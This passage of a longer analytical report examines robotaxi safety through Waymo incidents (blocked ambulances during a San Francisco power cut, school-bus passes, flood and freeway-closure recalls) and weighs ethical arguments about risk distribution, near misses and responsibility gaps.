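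Now suppose an ambulance in this city must travel along 20 of its 10,000 blocks, and each stopped taxi closes its block. With the first fleet, the chance that a stopped taxi is on the route at a random moment is about 1 in 9,000, and the driver can turn down the next street. When all 1,000 taxis in the second fleet have stopped, they close a tenth of the blocks. The chance that the route is clear is then 0.9 to the 20th power, or 12%, and the alternative routes are just as likely to be blocked.

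A limit on the average rate of failures can't protect a city from an event that happens once in several years and affects every car. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's target rates for improper stops and stranded cars take account of how long the stops last, how much they delay other vehicles and how large the fleet will be. This is better than simply counting stops, but a rate predicted from ordinary days would still miss such an event.

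To cover such events, a company would need a separate limit on how many cars may stop together in one area. It could update the fleet in batches so that a bad update reaches only some cars, and it could make sure a car can leave a traffic lane without a network connection. A second computer would not help if both computers depend on the same server.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

The best-documented cases come from the San Francisco power cut. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes three of them.

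At 2:20 p.m., the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to spend time moving it so that other units could get in. Later, a stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a 5:14 p.m. call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Shortly after 5:30 p.m., another Waymo blocked a fire unit heading to an active fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

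Dispatchers called that hotline 31 times during the evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The stalled cars took up this time while dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Reports of trouble with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because suspending new rides did not move the cars that had already stalled.

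Three obstructions are a small share of the 801 calls the fire department received in those 24 hours. The city gives no comparable figure for human drivers, who block ambulances too. But a human driver can usually see the flashing lights and move. When a driverless car fails to respond, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside microphone, and finally move the car themselves.

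Such cases also happen outside power cuts. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED. In another filing, SFMTA says that driverless cars had impeded San Francisco's first responders more than 50 times by August 7, 2023. Some of the cars drove over fire hoses, so not all of these cases involved a stopped car. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo and the city agreed that they relied too much on first responders to remove stalled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

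We can't tell from these accounts whether a delay made a patient worse or let a fire spread. For patients, it would be hard to tell even with full medical records. Suppose a ten-minute delay raises the risk of death for a certain kind of patient from 5% to 6%. Out of a hundred such patients who were delayed, six would die on average instead of five, and no doctor could say which of the six would have lived without the delay.

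The power cut also slowed the emergency services, and the city can't clearly separate its effect from that of the taxis. City staff recorded only some of the obstructions because they were busy with the emergency. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city's records show at least four such cases involving driverless cars.

If a patient dies because a taxi delayed the ambulance, the death will probably not appear in any count of robotaxi injuries, since those counts are based on crashes. Better data on the stops would at least show how often this might happen. San Francisco has asked for the time, place and duration of each stop, to compare with its own emergency records. Waymo volunteered the totals for December 20 but still treats the detailed data as confidential.

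## Do failures that injure nobody count?

A driverless taxi can block an ambulance by stopping whenever it is unsure, or run over a child by driving on when it should stop. Since September 2025, Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, and one drove into floodwater. The published accounts of these events mention no injuries. Waymo still issued four recalls over them, and California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. These responses look excessive if only injuries matter for public safety, as the first premise of the argument for unsupervised taxis holds.

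### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers generally have to stop for an American school bus with its stop arm out because children may be about to cross the road, and the bus can hide them.

In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

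Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, most of the fleet received new software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car would sometimes slow or stop for a school bus, wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the stop arm was still out. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this problem with the older software.

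Waymo found the first known case, from September 22, through its own monitoring. The car slowed to 5 mph and then went past. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The school districts' counts are higher. Austin documented 19 violations and Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply.

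By late January 2026, Austin's count had risen to 23, and Education Week (2026) reported that violations had continued after the recall. According to the NTSB, a Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route two days after the January 12 case, in which a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the company's fix for school bus incidents was adequate. The agency had found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

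That finding is weaker evidence of a failed repair than it seems. Waymo drove about 18 million miles between mid-September 2025 and the end of the repair. If NHTSA's count runs up to the start of the query, the period after the repair includes roughly 38 weeks of school and, because the fleet was growing, about six times as many miles as the period before. If the repair had achieved nothing, we would expect about six in seven incidents to have happened after it. If only slightly more than half did, the rate per mile fell by about five-sixths. But even if the rate fell that much, cars were still passing school buses months after the company thought it had solved the problem.

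The query and the NTSB's separate investigation were still open at the end of November. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

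Waymo changed its maps and stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It applied these limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the incident as an interim remedy. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report.

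The construction zone cases involved more cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April, five on the same day, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

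Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars by June 29. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closed zone.

A series of incidents led California to ban Waymos from its freeways. On November 5, three of the cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrections.

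Waymo filed a new recall on November 19 over its driverless cars entering closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such entries. The company is keeping its driverless cars off freeways for now.

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, already installed; NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
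| May 2026 | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy pending when Waymo filed |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Software update and better information about planned closures |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 | Still in development |

On the same day in November, Waymo filed another recall, over intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. This one came after a collision involving a Waymo that had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company had finished updating its software for this problem on November 6.

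### How little 20 harmless passes prove

If a child is crossing in front of the car in one of every 10,000 illegal passes, the chance that 20 passes all happen with no child in the way is 99.8%. If a child is there in one of every 100 passes, the chance is still 82%. Twenty harmless passes are therefore likely at either rate and reveal little about which rate is correct. By the 3/n rule, showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a child in the way.

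Twelve citations in seven weeks is a rate of about 60 in a school year. At that rate, one of these cars would meet a crossing child about every 170 years if the chance per cited incident were one in 10,000, and about every 20 months if it were one in 100.

The Austin case with the crossing student gives a rough idea of how often a child is crossing during a pass. It was one of the 25 violations the two districts documented, or 4%. If a crossing child were present in only one pass out of 10,000, the chance of seeing even one in 25 would be about one in 400. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.1% to 20%, and the published account doesn't include how close the car came to the student. Still, this one case is better evidence of the danger than the absence of injuries in all 25.

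A car that meets a crossing child can still brake, so the chance of hitting a child is lower than the chance of meeting one. Waymo makes this point in its filing with NHTSA, noting that the sensors for detecting people kept working fully while the cars passed the buses. If the car stopped in time for 99 out of 100 crossing children, a one in 100 chance of meeting a child would become a one in 10,000 chance of hitting one. But no car can brake for a child it can't yet detect. In Santa Monica, a Waymo braked hard and still hit a child who came out from behind a double-parked SUV, and a school bus hides children even better than an SUV does.

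Luck played an even clearer role in San Antonio, where a Waymo car went into a creek. The software would have made the same mistake with or without somebody inside. If Waymo's cars in Texas are empty as often as those in California, the chance that the car was occupied was close to even.

### Why count a failure that hurt nobody?

The strongest reason to count failures that injure nobody is that they allow a company to repair a hazard before it injures anyone. Waymo found the school bus fault because its engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often, and it had installed a correction eight weeks after the first known case. If it had waited until a child was injured, the correction might have come years later. The average injury rate wouldn't have revealed the fault, since encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of the fleet's driving.

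Someone who cares only about injuries can fully accept this reason, because a near miss changes the estimate of how many people the taxis will injure in future. The first premise then has to refer to the risk of injury, not just to the injuries recorded so far. That seems the right reading, but it makes the case for unsupervised taxis harder to prove, because a low injury record is no longer enough to show that the risk is low.

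A second reason to count these failures depends less directly on injuries. Some traffic rules let people do their work, or cross the road, without watching every car. A road crew puts out cones so that its members can look at the asphalt. If cars sometimes drive between the cones, the crew has to post a lookout or work behind heavier barriers, even if no car ever hits anyone. A school bus driver who can't rely on cars to obey the stop arm has to hold the children back until every car has visibly stopped. A count of injuries leaves out these burdens on other people.

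California's DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the company's cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", according to a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. That helps show how much harm the cars have done, but it does little to answer a complaint about what could happen next time.

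### Human drivers pass school buses too

People do the same things, and probably more often, which is the best argument against treating these failures as disqualifying. Each year, an association of state school transport officials asks American bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day, and the results imply tens of millions in a school year. In the January 12 case in Austin, five human drivers also passed the bus that the Waymo passed.

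A rough comparison suggests that Waymo's cars, even while they had the fault, may have illegally passed school buses less often than human drivers do. If human drivers make 30 million illegal passes a year over about 3.3 trillion miles, they make one per 110,000 miles. Waymo received 12 citations over about 14 million miles, or one per 1.2 million. This comparison is biased in Waymo's favour, though, because the human figure comes from bus drivers, who count every pass they see, while a citation usually requires a camera and a district that pursues the case. Robotaxis also drive many of their miles at night, when school buses are not running.

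A fair comparison of human drivers and Waymo's software would use the share of stopped school buses that each passes illegally. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this and still decided on the December software recall, but the filing contains no figures.

If robotaxis do pass stopped school buses less often than the drivers they replace, banning them would make children less safe at bus stops. That would be a good reason not to ban them, but companies should still fix the fault. A fine corrects at most one human driver, while a taxi company can correct thousands of cars with one update, often at a modest cost per car. The British rule that risks be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) would require the correction even if the cars were already better than human drivers.

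Three Waymo cars entered the same freeway closure on November 5, and seven had driven between cones on a single day in May. Waymo described the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. But the cars share their software, so when one enters a closure, that is evidence of how the others would behave.

### Which near misses predict injuries?

Safety engineers have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If the harmless and serious accidents have different causes, reducing the harmless ones won't necessarily reduce the serious ones in proportion, though many safety managers concluded from Heinrich's ratio that it would. A factory can prevent hundreds of small slips by cleaning its floors and still have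 the same risk of an explosion.

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies greatly with the type of event. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which Virginia Tech published in 2006, recorded ordinary drivers for about a year. It found 25 near-crashes with the vehicle ahead for every crash into it, but only two near-crashes per crash in events involving a single vehicle. A company that added all near-crashes together would therefore give far too much weight to close following and too little to leaving the road.

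A near miss is most informative when only chance separates it from an injury. The school bus cases fit this description, since the same mistake would have been far more dangerous if a child had stepped out a second earlier. Driving into a closed freeway lane with workers in it is similar. A taxi that brakes sharply for a shadow on an empty street also has a fault, but the danger depends on how often another car is close behind.

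A count of violations also cannot replace the injury record. While its cars were illegally passing school buses, Waymo continued to report far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, so a regulator who looked only at the violations would overestimate the fleet's total danger.

### How regulators classify harmless events

NHTSA's investigation forms have separate lines for all incidents, crashes or fires, injury incidents, the number of injuries, and fatal incidents. When NHTSA opened its investigation into the Santa Monica crash, it entered 1 on each of the first four lines. A Waymo that passes a school bus and hits nobody would appear only on the first line. The form therefore includes events without injury, but a pass on an empty street would look the same on it as one with a child in the road.

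NHTSA also has trouble learning about such events. Its reporting order for automated vehicles covers crashes, so a company doesn't have to report an illegal pass that doesn't cause one. The agency learned of the Atlanta case from a media report. Once it opens an investigation, it can ask for much more information. It issued *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to establish the scope of the problem and identify similar incidents, although nobody had been hurt.

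International aviation rules classify the most informative cases as "serious incidents", meaning those in which there was a high probability of an accident, and investigators examine them even if nobody is hurt. A similar category for robotaxis could include the car that drove on past the crossing student and leave out one that rolled slowly over a stop line at an empty junction. But somebody would have to judge the probability of an accident each time, and companies would have an incentive to judge it low.

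Companies also have an incentive not to look for near misses. Waymo found the September 22 case through its monitoring, although nobody had issued a citation. A company with worse monitoring would have missed it and looked safer. If regulators punished companies based only on the number of incidents they recorded, they would reward poor monitoring.

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to penalise them. A similar system might persuade taxi companies to report more near misses, but if all the reports stayed confidential, the public couldn't check whether the cars were improving. For school buses, a simpler option is for Waymo to publish how many stopped buses its cars encounter and how many they pass. Districts such as Austin, which has cameras on its buses, could check the second number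 against their own recordings.

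## Do fewer injuries overall make the remaining ones acceptable?

Even if a company repaired every fault it found, its taxis would still injure some people. If they injure fewer people than human drivers would have, that is a strong reason to allow them. But a lower total doesn't justify every remaining injury, because the taxis may endanger people who were safer before, or hurt people in ways the company could cheaply have prevented.

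1. Driverless taxis kill and injure fewer people than human drivers would.
2. Nobody has a better claim to the old pattern of harm than anyone else has to the new one.
3. If nobody has a better claim, we should choose whichever pattern harms fewer people.
4. So a city may allow the taxis, and perhaps must.

Premise 2 addresses the objection that driverless taxis injure some people who would have been unharmed if humans had kept driving. The people whom the taxis save from injury could object just as strongly to keeping human drivers.

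### The cost of waiting

The case for accepting the remaining injuries is strongest when we count the people who die while a country waits for better cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 possible futures that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The 20-year delay results in 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of waiting. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every future Kalra and Groves modelled.

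Early release helps because the cars replace human drivers sooner, and because they improve as they drive more miles. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* adds that a company learns of one car's serious mistake immediately and can correct the whole fleet within days or weeks. But Waymo's first correction for cars passing stopped school buses took eight weeks, and its cars kept passing them afterwards.

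Kalra thought the right time to release driverless cars was "probably somewhere in between" when they beat the average driver and when they are nearly perfect. She did not recommend releasing them at the earlier point because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, also warn that low tolerance for driverless accidents could delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of the self-driving company Nuro and says he had no influence on the report.

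The model compares delays of decades, but regulators today usually have to decide about weeks or months. If Waymo stopped its whole fleet for a week and people drove the same 4 million miles, there would be about 12 more injury crashes at the benchmark rates, roughly one of them serious. Any decision to suspend the whole service over a single fault should take those extra crashes into account. Keeping the cars away from schools at drop-off time while engineers repair the fault would lead to only a small fraction as many.

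The argument also better supports the claim that a city may allow the taxis than the claim that it must. A city would have to allow them only if nothing else would prevent as many injuries for the same effort. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, points out that alcohol locks, speed limiters and attention monitors could prevent many of the crashes that human drivers cause. He would therefore compare driverless cars with human-driven cars that have such devices. But no country required alcohol locks in all new cars when he wrote, and he concedes that driverless cars may be safer than the cars people will actually drive.

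Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises the industry for presenting its cars as the lever in the trolley problem, which saves five people by killing one. This is a fair objection to the claim that we are obliged to adopt driverless cars, but a much weaker objection to the claim that we are permitted to.

### The school-zone thought experiment

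Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a lower total number of deaths is not enough. He imagines that all American cars become driverless tomorrow and yearly road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked school-zone crossing, killed by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen.

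The case is consistent with premise 1, since 30,000 fewer people die. Its point also isn't just that children lose more years of life, because fewer years are lost in total. If each child loses 70 years and each of today's victims loses 40, the total falls from 1.6 million years to 700,000.

The case is a counterexample to premise 2. Human drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages in 2022, and few of them could have been children in school crossings, so nearly all of the 10,000 children would otherwise have lived. With roughly 54 million Americans aged 5 to 17, each child's yearly risk of dying this way would be about 185 in a million. That is nearly twice the level that Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Even before anyone had died, children could object that the change makes everyone else safer at their expense.

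Koopman asks which headline would get more attention, "30,000 lives saved!" or one about the children. That question is about what the public would accept, but the children's objection would be equally valid if no newspaper reported it.

Someone who judges the cars by total deaths could still answer that rejecting them would kill 30,000 more people. If a country had only these two options, I don't think the thought experiment would settle which to choose. But a real company has a third option because it can make its cars stop at red lights. The thought experiment therefore shows that a good total does not excuse the company from looking for such an option.

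The case combines an unfair shift of risk with dangerous lawbreaking. Koopman and Widen invented two other cases that help separate the two problems. In the first, total deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Those children could object to the shift even if the cars broke no law. In the second, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians are much safer, so they have no reason to want human drivers back, but they can still demand that the company repair the cars.

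Koopman calls such a pattern a risk hot spot, meaning a set of incidents that share a cause or affect the same group of people. The industry already applies this idea to human drivers when it points out that computers don't drink or look at phones. His examples for driverless cars include floodwater, construction closures and emergency scenes.

There is no sign yet that Waymo has shifted risk onto pedestrians as a group. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. At those rates, its taxis would injure as many pedestrians as human drivers only if they drove 13 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But Waymo's published comparison has no separate rates for children, road workers or wheelchair users, so the risk to a smaller group like these could have risen even though the total fell.

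### Several limits that must all hold

Official ethics bodies had already required more than a lower total of injuries. The German Ethics Commission's second rule of 2017 requires a positive risk balance. Its third rule, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, accepts technologically unavoidable risks once that balance is positive. The imaginary school-zone cars would satisfy the second rule, but the deaths they cause would not be acceptable under the third, because running red lights is avoidable. The commission also wanted to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, and it prohibited programming a car to choose which particular people to harm in an unavoidable crash.

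A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. It also recommended that automated cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

Koopman and Widen want a fleet to meet several separate limits. Koopman takes this approach from Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". A design must be good enough in every respect, and excellence in one can't make up for failure in another. Koopman lists eight limits, which the table's last column compares with the evidence about Waymo.

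| Limit | What it requires | Waymo in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm than comparable human driving | Met for injuries; unproven for deaths |
| Defensive driving | Avoiding crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | Uncertain; its cars react quickly, but may drive too fast near schools |
| No risk transfer | No substantial rise in risk for an identifiable group | Probably met for pedestrians; unknown for smaller groups |
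| No unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Not met; the freeway remedy is still in development |
| Road rules | Obeying the law unless there is a good reason not to | Doubtful, because of the school buses and closed lanes |
| No negligence | Nothing that could cost a human driver their licence | Unclear; thousands of cars share one "driver", so violations are hard to count |
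| Industry standards | Following the industry's own safety standards | Hard for outsiders to check |
| Transport as a whole | No rise in total risk through extra driving or fewer bus and train passengers | Depends on which trips the taxis replace |

Whether any fleet could meet all eight limits at once depends on how strictly we read them. A large fleet keeps running into new kinds of problems, so it will nearly always have some unresolved defect. It could meet the limit on unresolved defects only if that limit allowed time for repairs and the company kept its cars out of the affected situations until the repairs were done.

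The limit on risk transfer is also impossible to meet if groups can be as small as we like. Someone who gives up a bus for a robotaxi may be less safe than before, and so may people on a street where empty taxis wait. A group can also appear worse off by chance. If a regulator checks 20 groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off even if the taxis endanger none of them. The regulator would have to choose the groups in advance and decide how large an increase in risk matters.

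Koopman allows for much of this. He writes of "substantive" increases in risk and "justifiable" departures from the rules, sets several limits relative to human drivers, and says that perfection is not the goal. On this reading, a careful company could probably meet the limits on its own driving. Meeting the limit on transport as a whole would also require help from the city, since a taxi company doesn't control bus fares or how many people travel.

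His strongest claim, that failing even one limit makes a design unacceptable, is harder to defend. He compares the limits to air and water in a sealed room, where extra air can't replace missing water. But a fleet that slightly exceeds one limit may still be preventing hundreds of injuries, while a lack of water kills everyone in the room. A better response is to restrict the service where it fails, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets. If the failure affects all driving, the whole fleet has to stop.

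### Riders agreed to the risk, but pedestrians didn't

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to weighing total risks against total benefits without asking who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), he first sorts people into three roles, which can overlap: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit, and those who decide. A robotaxi passenger has all three roles, at least for that trip. The company's managers decide and benefit, but their decisions mostly expose other people. A pedestrian is exposed without having decided anything, and benefits only if the taxi replaces a more dangerous driver.

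Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may sometimes override this right. Without exceptions, it would forbid all driving. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to decide when a risk is small enough for the right to lapse. Hansson would instead allow the exposure if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

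Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, so their lack of consent isn't an objection specific to robotaxis. Hansson's test is whether they benefit, and even pedestrians who never ride in a robotaxi do if the taxis make walking safer. If walking becomes more dangerous while riding becomes safer, the system fails his test however much total harm falls. In Koopman's example, affluent robotaxi passengers face no risk, but three times as many pedestrians die. Total deaths fall by more than 40%, while people who cannot afford the taxis bear the added risk.

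Companies have a reason to shift risk from passengers to pedestrians, because only passengers pay them. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) gives reasons to doubt that firms would follow an ethical restriction that reduced their profits. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that the car should by default put the higher chance of harm on its user, who chose a risky activity, rather than on an innocent outsider. This argument is more convincing when the user owns the car than when the user is a taxi passenger, who has much less influence over the risk than the company does.

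The same conflict arises each time the software chooses a path. One path might give the passenger a 1 in a million risk of injury and a cyclist a 9 in a million risk, while another gives each of them a 6 in a million risk. The first has the lower total, 10 instead of 12, but the second divides the risk equally. The planning software of Geisslinger and colleagues weighs the total risk, equality, the worst possible injury, and who created the danger. It also rejects paths above a maximum risk, unless no better path exists. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a company that chose them in private could favour its passengers without breaking any traffic law.

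### Fair before the crash, or fair to the person it injures?

Some philosophers refuse to add up harms to different people. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if every set of principles that permits it could reasonably be rejected by somebody, and people may object only on their own behalf. Sparing ten million people slight discomfort therefore can't justify one person's death.

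Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates a disagreement among contractualists about risk with the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Each person living there has a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. On the "ex ante" view, which judges the risk before anyone is hurt, Jeb's objection is tiny compared with the benefits of flying. But ten million people live under flight paths, so about ten of them will be severely injured. On the "ex post" view, we must consider the full objection of someone who will lose an arm, even though we don't yet know who it will be. That objection outweighs any passenger's inconvenience, so we would have to ban flying and many other ordinary activities.

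The two views conflict less when the taxis lower everybody's risk. Judged beforehand, nobody has a reason to prefer human drivers. Judged afterwards, a person killed by a taxi has the strongest possible objection, but human drivers would also have killed somebody with an equally strong objection, so neither view counts against the taxis.

The victims may still have a claim to compensation. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view, which judges a risk by people's prospects before anyone is harmed, can't explain why someone who loses an arm should be compensated for the arm and not just for a one in a million chance of losing it. If he is right, a company can't answer an injured person's claim by saying that the risk was low and fair beforehand.

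Judging fairness beforehand also creates a problem with undiscovered hot spots. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, considers a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another saves 999,000 unharmed but fails for the 1,000 who have a particular genetic trait. If we know which children have the trait, the ex ante view rejects the second vaccine because those children would be certain to die. If a computer failure destroys the list of their names, each child appears to have a 99.9% chance of survival, and the view allows the same vaccine. Rüger finds it implausible that losing a list could make such a difference.

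Suppose a taxi's software often fails to recognise wheelchair users at night. If the company knows this, wheelchair users can object that it exposes them to a special danger. If it has never tested for this failure, the danger appears to be spread over everyone, so the company could make its fleet look fairer by not checking whom it endangers. Johann Frick, whose version of the ex ante view Rüger criticises, would accept ignorance as an excuse only when finding out would cost more than we could reasonably expect someone to spend. Testing cars with wheelchair users at night is cheap, so a taxi company would not have that excuse.

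### Is a death worse when no human was in control?

Some people think a death caused by a machine is worse in kind, because nobody was driving and there may be nobody to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described this as a "responsibility gap": if a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, describe four such gaps from later work:

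- No human deserves blame for the harm.
- People can't explain the machine's behaviour to each other.
- Citizens can't get an explanation of a public agency's decision.
- The designers and users don't recognise their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

Their remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Its "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to people, such as the need to avoid injuring a child. Its "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. That person can be a designer or work in a control centre, and doesn't have to be at the steering wheel.

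When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, they failed the tracking condition because they did not respond properly to the reason for stopping. But people at the company had designed the software, noticed the fault, and decided on the recall. This supports the reply that designers and operators do exercise control, although before and after the drive. They also bear more responsibility, since one decision affects thousands of cars.

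A supervisor in the driver's seat may be blamed for a crash they had no real chance to prevent. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated system, so a crash that develops in two seconds may happen before the supervisor can take control.

Some gaps would remain even with good designers, because an event may be so unusual that nobody could reasonably have prepared for it. Human driving has such cases too. Kauppinen discusses a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in freak circumstances and threatens a pedestrian. The driver bears some responsibility for choosing to drive, but deserves no moral criticism. If the pedestrian dies, we don't usually think this death is worse than one caused by a drunk driver. Lundgren likewise sees no clear reason why policymakers should pay more attention to machines'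 decisions about who lives or dies than to people's.

Even if a death caused by a driverless car is worse than one caused by a human driver, we would have to say how much worse. If driverless cars cut a country's road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, each death they caused would have to count more than four times as much as one caused by a human driver before the old total became preferable. Such a large difference seems hard to justify to the families of the people human drivers would have killed. The responsibility gap is a better reason to make companies name the people who approve each release, keep records, and explain crashes to the victims than to keep driverless cars off the road.

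### Waymo's reply, and what remains in dispute

Waymo does not argue that fewer injuries overall are enough to make the remaining ones acceptable. Favarò and colleagues, citing Koopman and Widen, describe choosing between total injuries and behaviour in single events as a "false choice" and treat the two as complementary. A crash rate can show that a fleet injures too many people even if every incident looks excusable, and a single illegal pass can reveal a dangerous fault before it affects the rate. Favarò and colleagues also reject the idea that one side of the debate cares only about outcomes and the other only about rules.

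This brings Waymo much closer to its critics than the industry's slogans suggest. They disagree mainly about what to do when the results conflict. Suppose a new version of the software is expected to cut injury crashes by 5%, but passes stopped school buses slightly more often than the company's target allows. Under Koopman's approach, the company may not release it until engineers fix the fault. At Waymo, failing one criterion doesn't automatically rule out a release, so the safety board could block it, limit where the cars drive, or approve it because of the other results.

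Waymo's flexibility could save lives when a limit is badly chosen or the failure is trivial. It also lets a company under commercial pressure excuse a serious fault more easily. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens because Waymo doesn't publish its targets or a list of the releases it has blocked. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman want companies to explain the cause of each incident, describe the repair, and show on a public dashboard whether it is working. For school buses, such a dashboard would let parents see whether the children at their own stop are getting safer, which a citywide injury rate can't show.

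## What does the law demand when nobody is supervising?

In the European Union, an authority has to assess a driverless taxi's driving system before the maker can sell the car. The United States doesn't require federal approval of the driving system, although some states require a permit.

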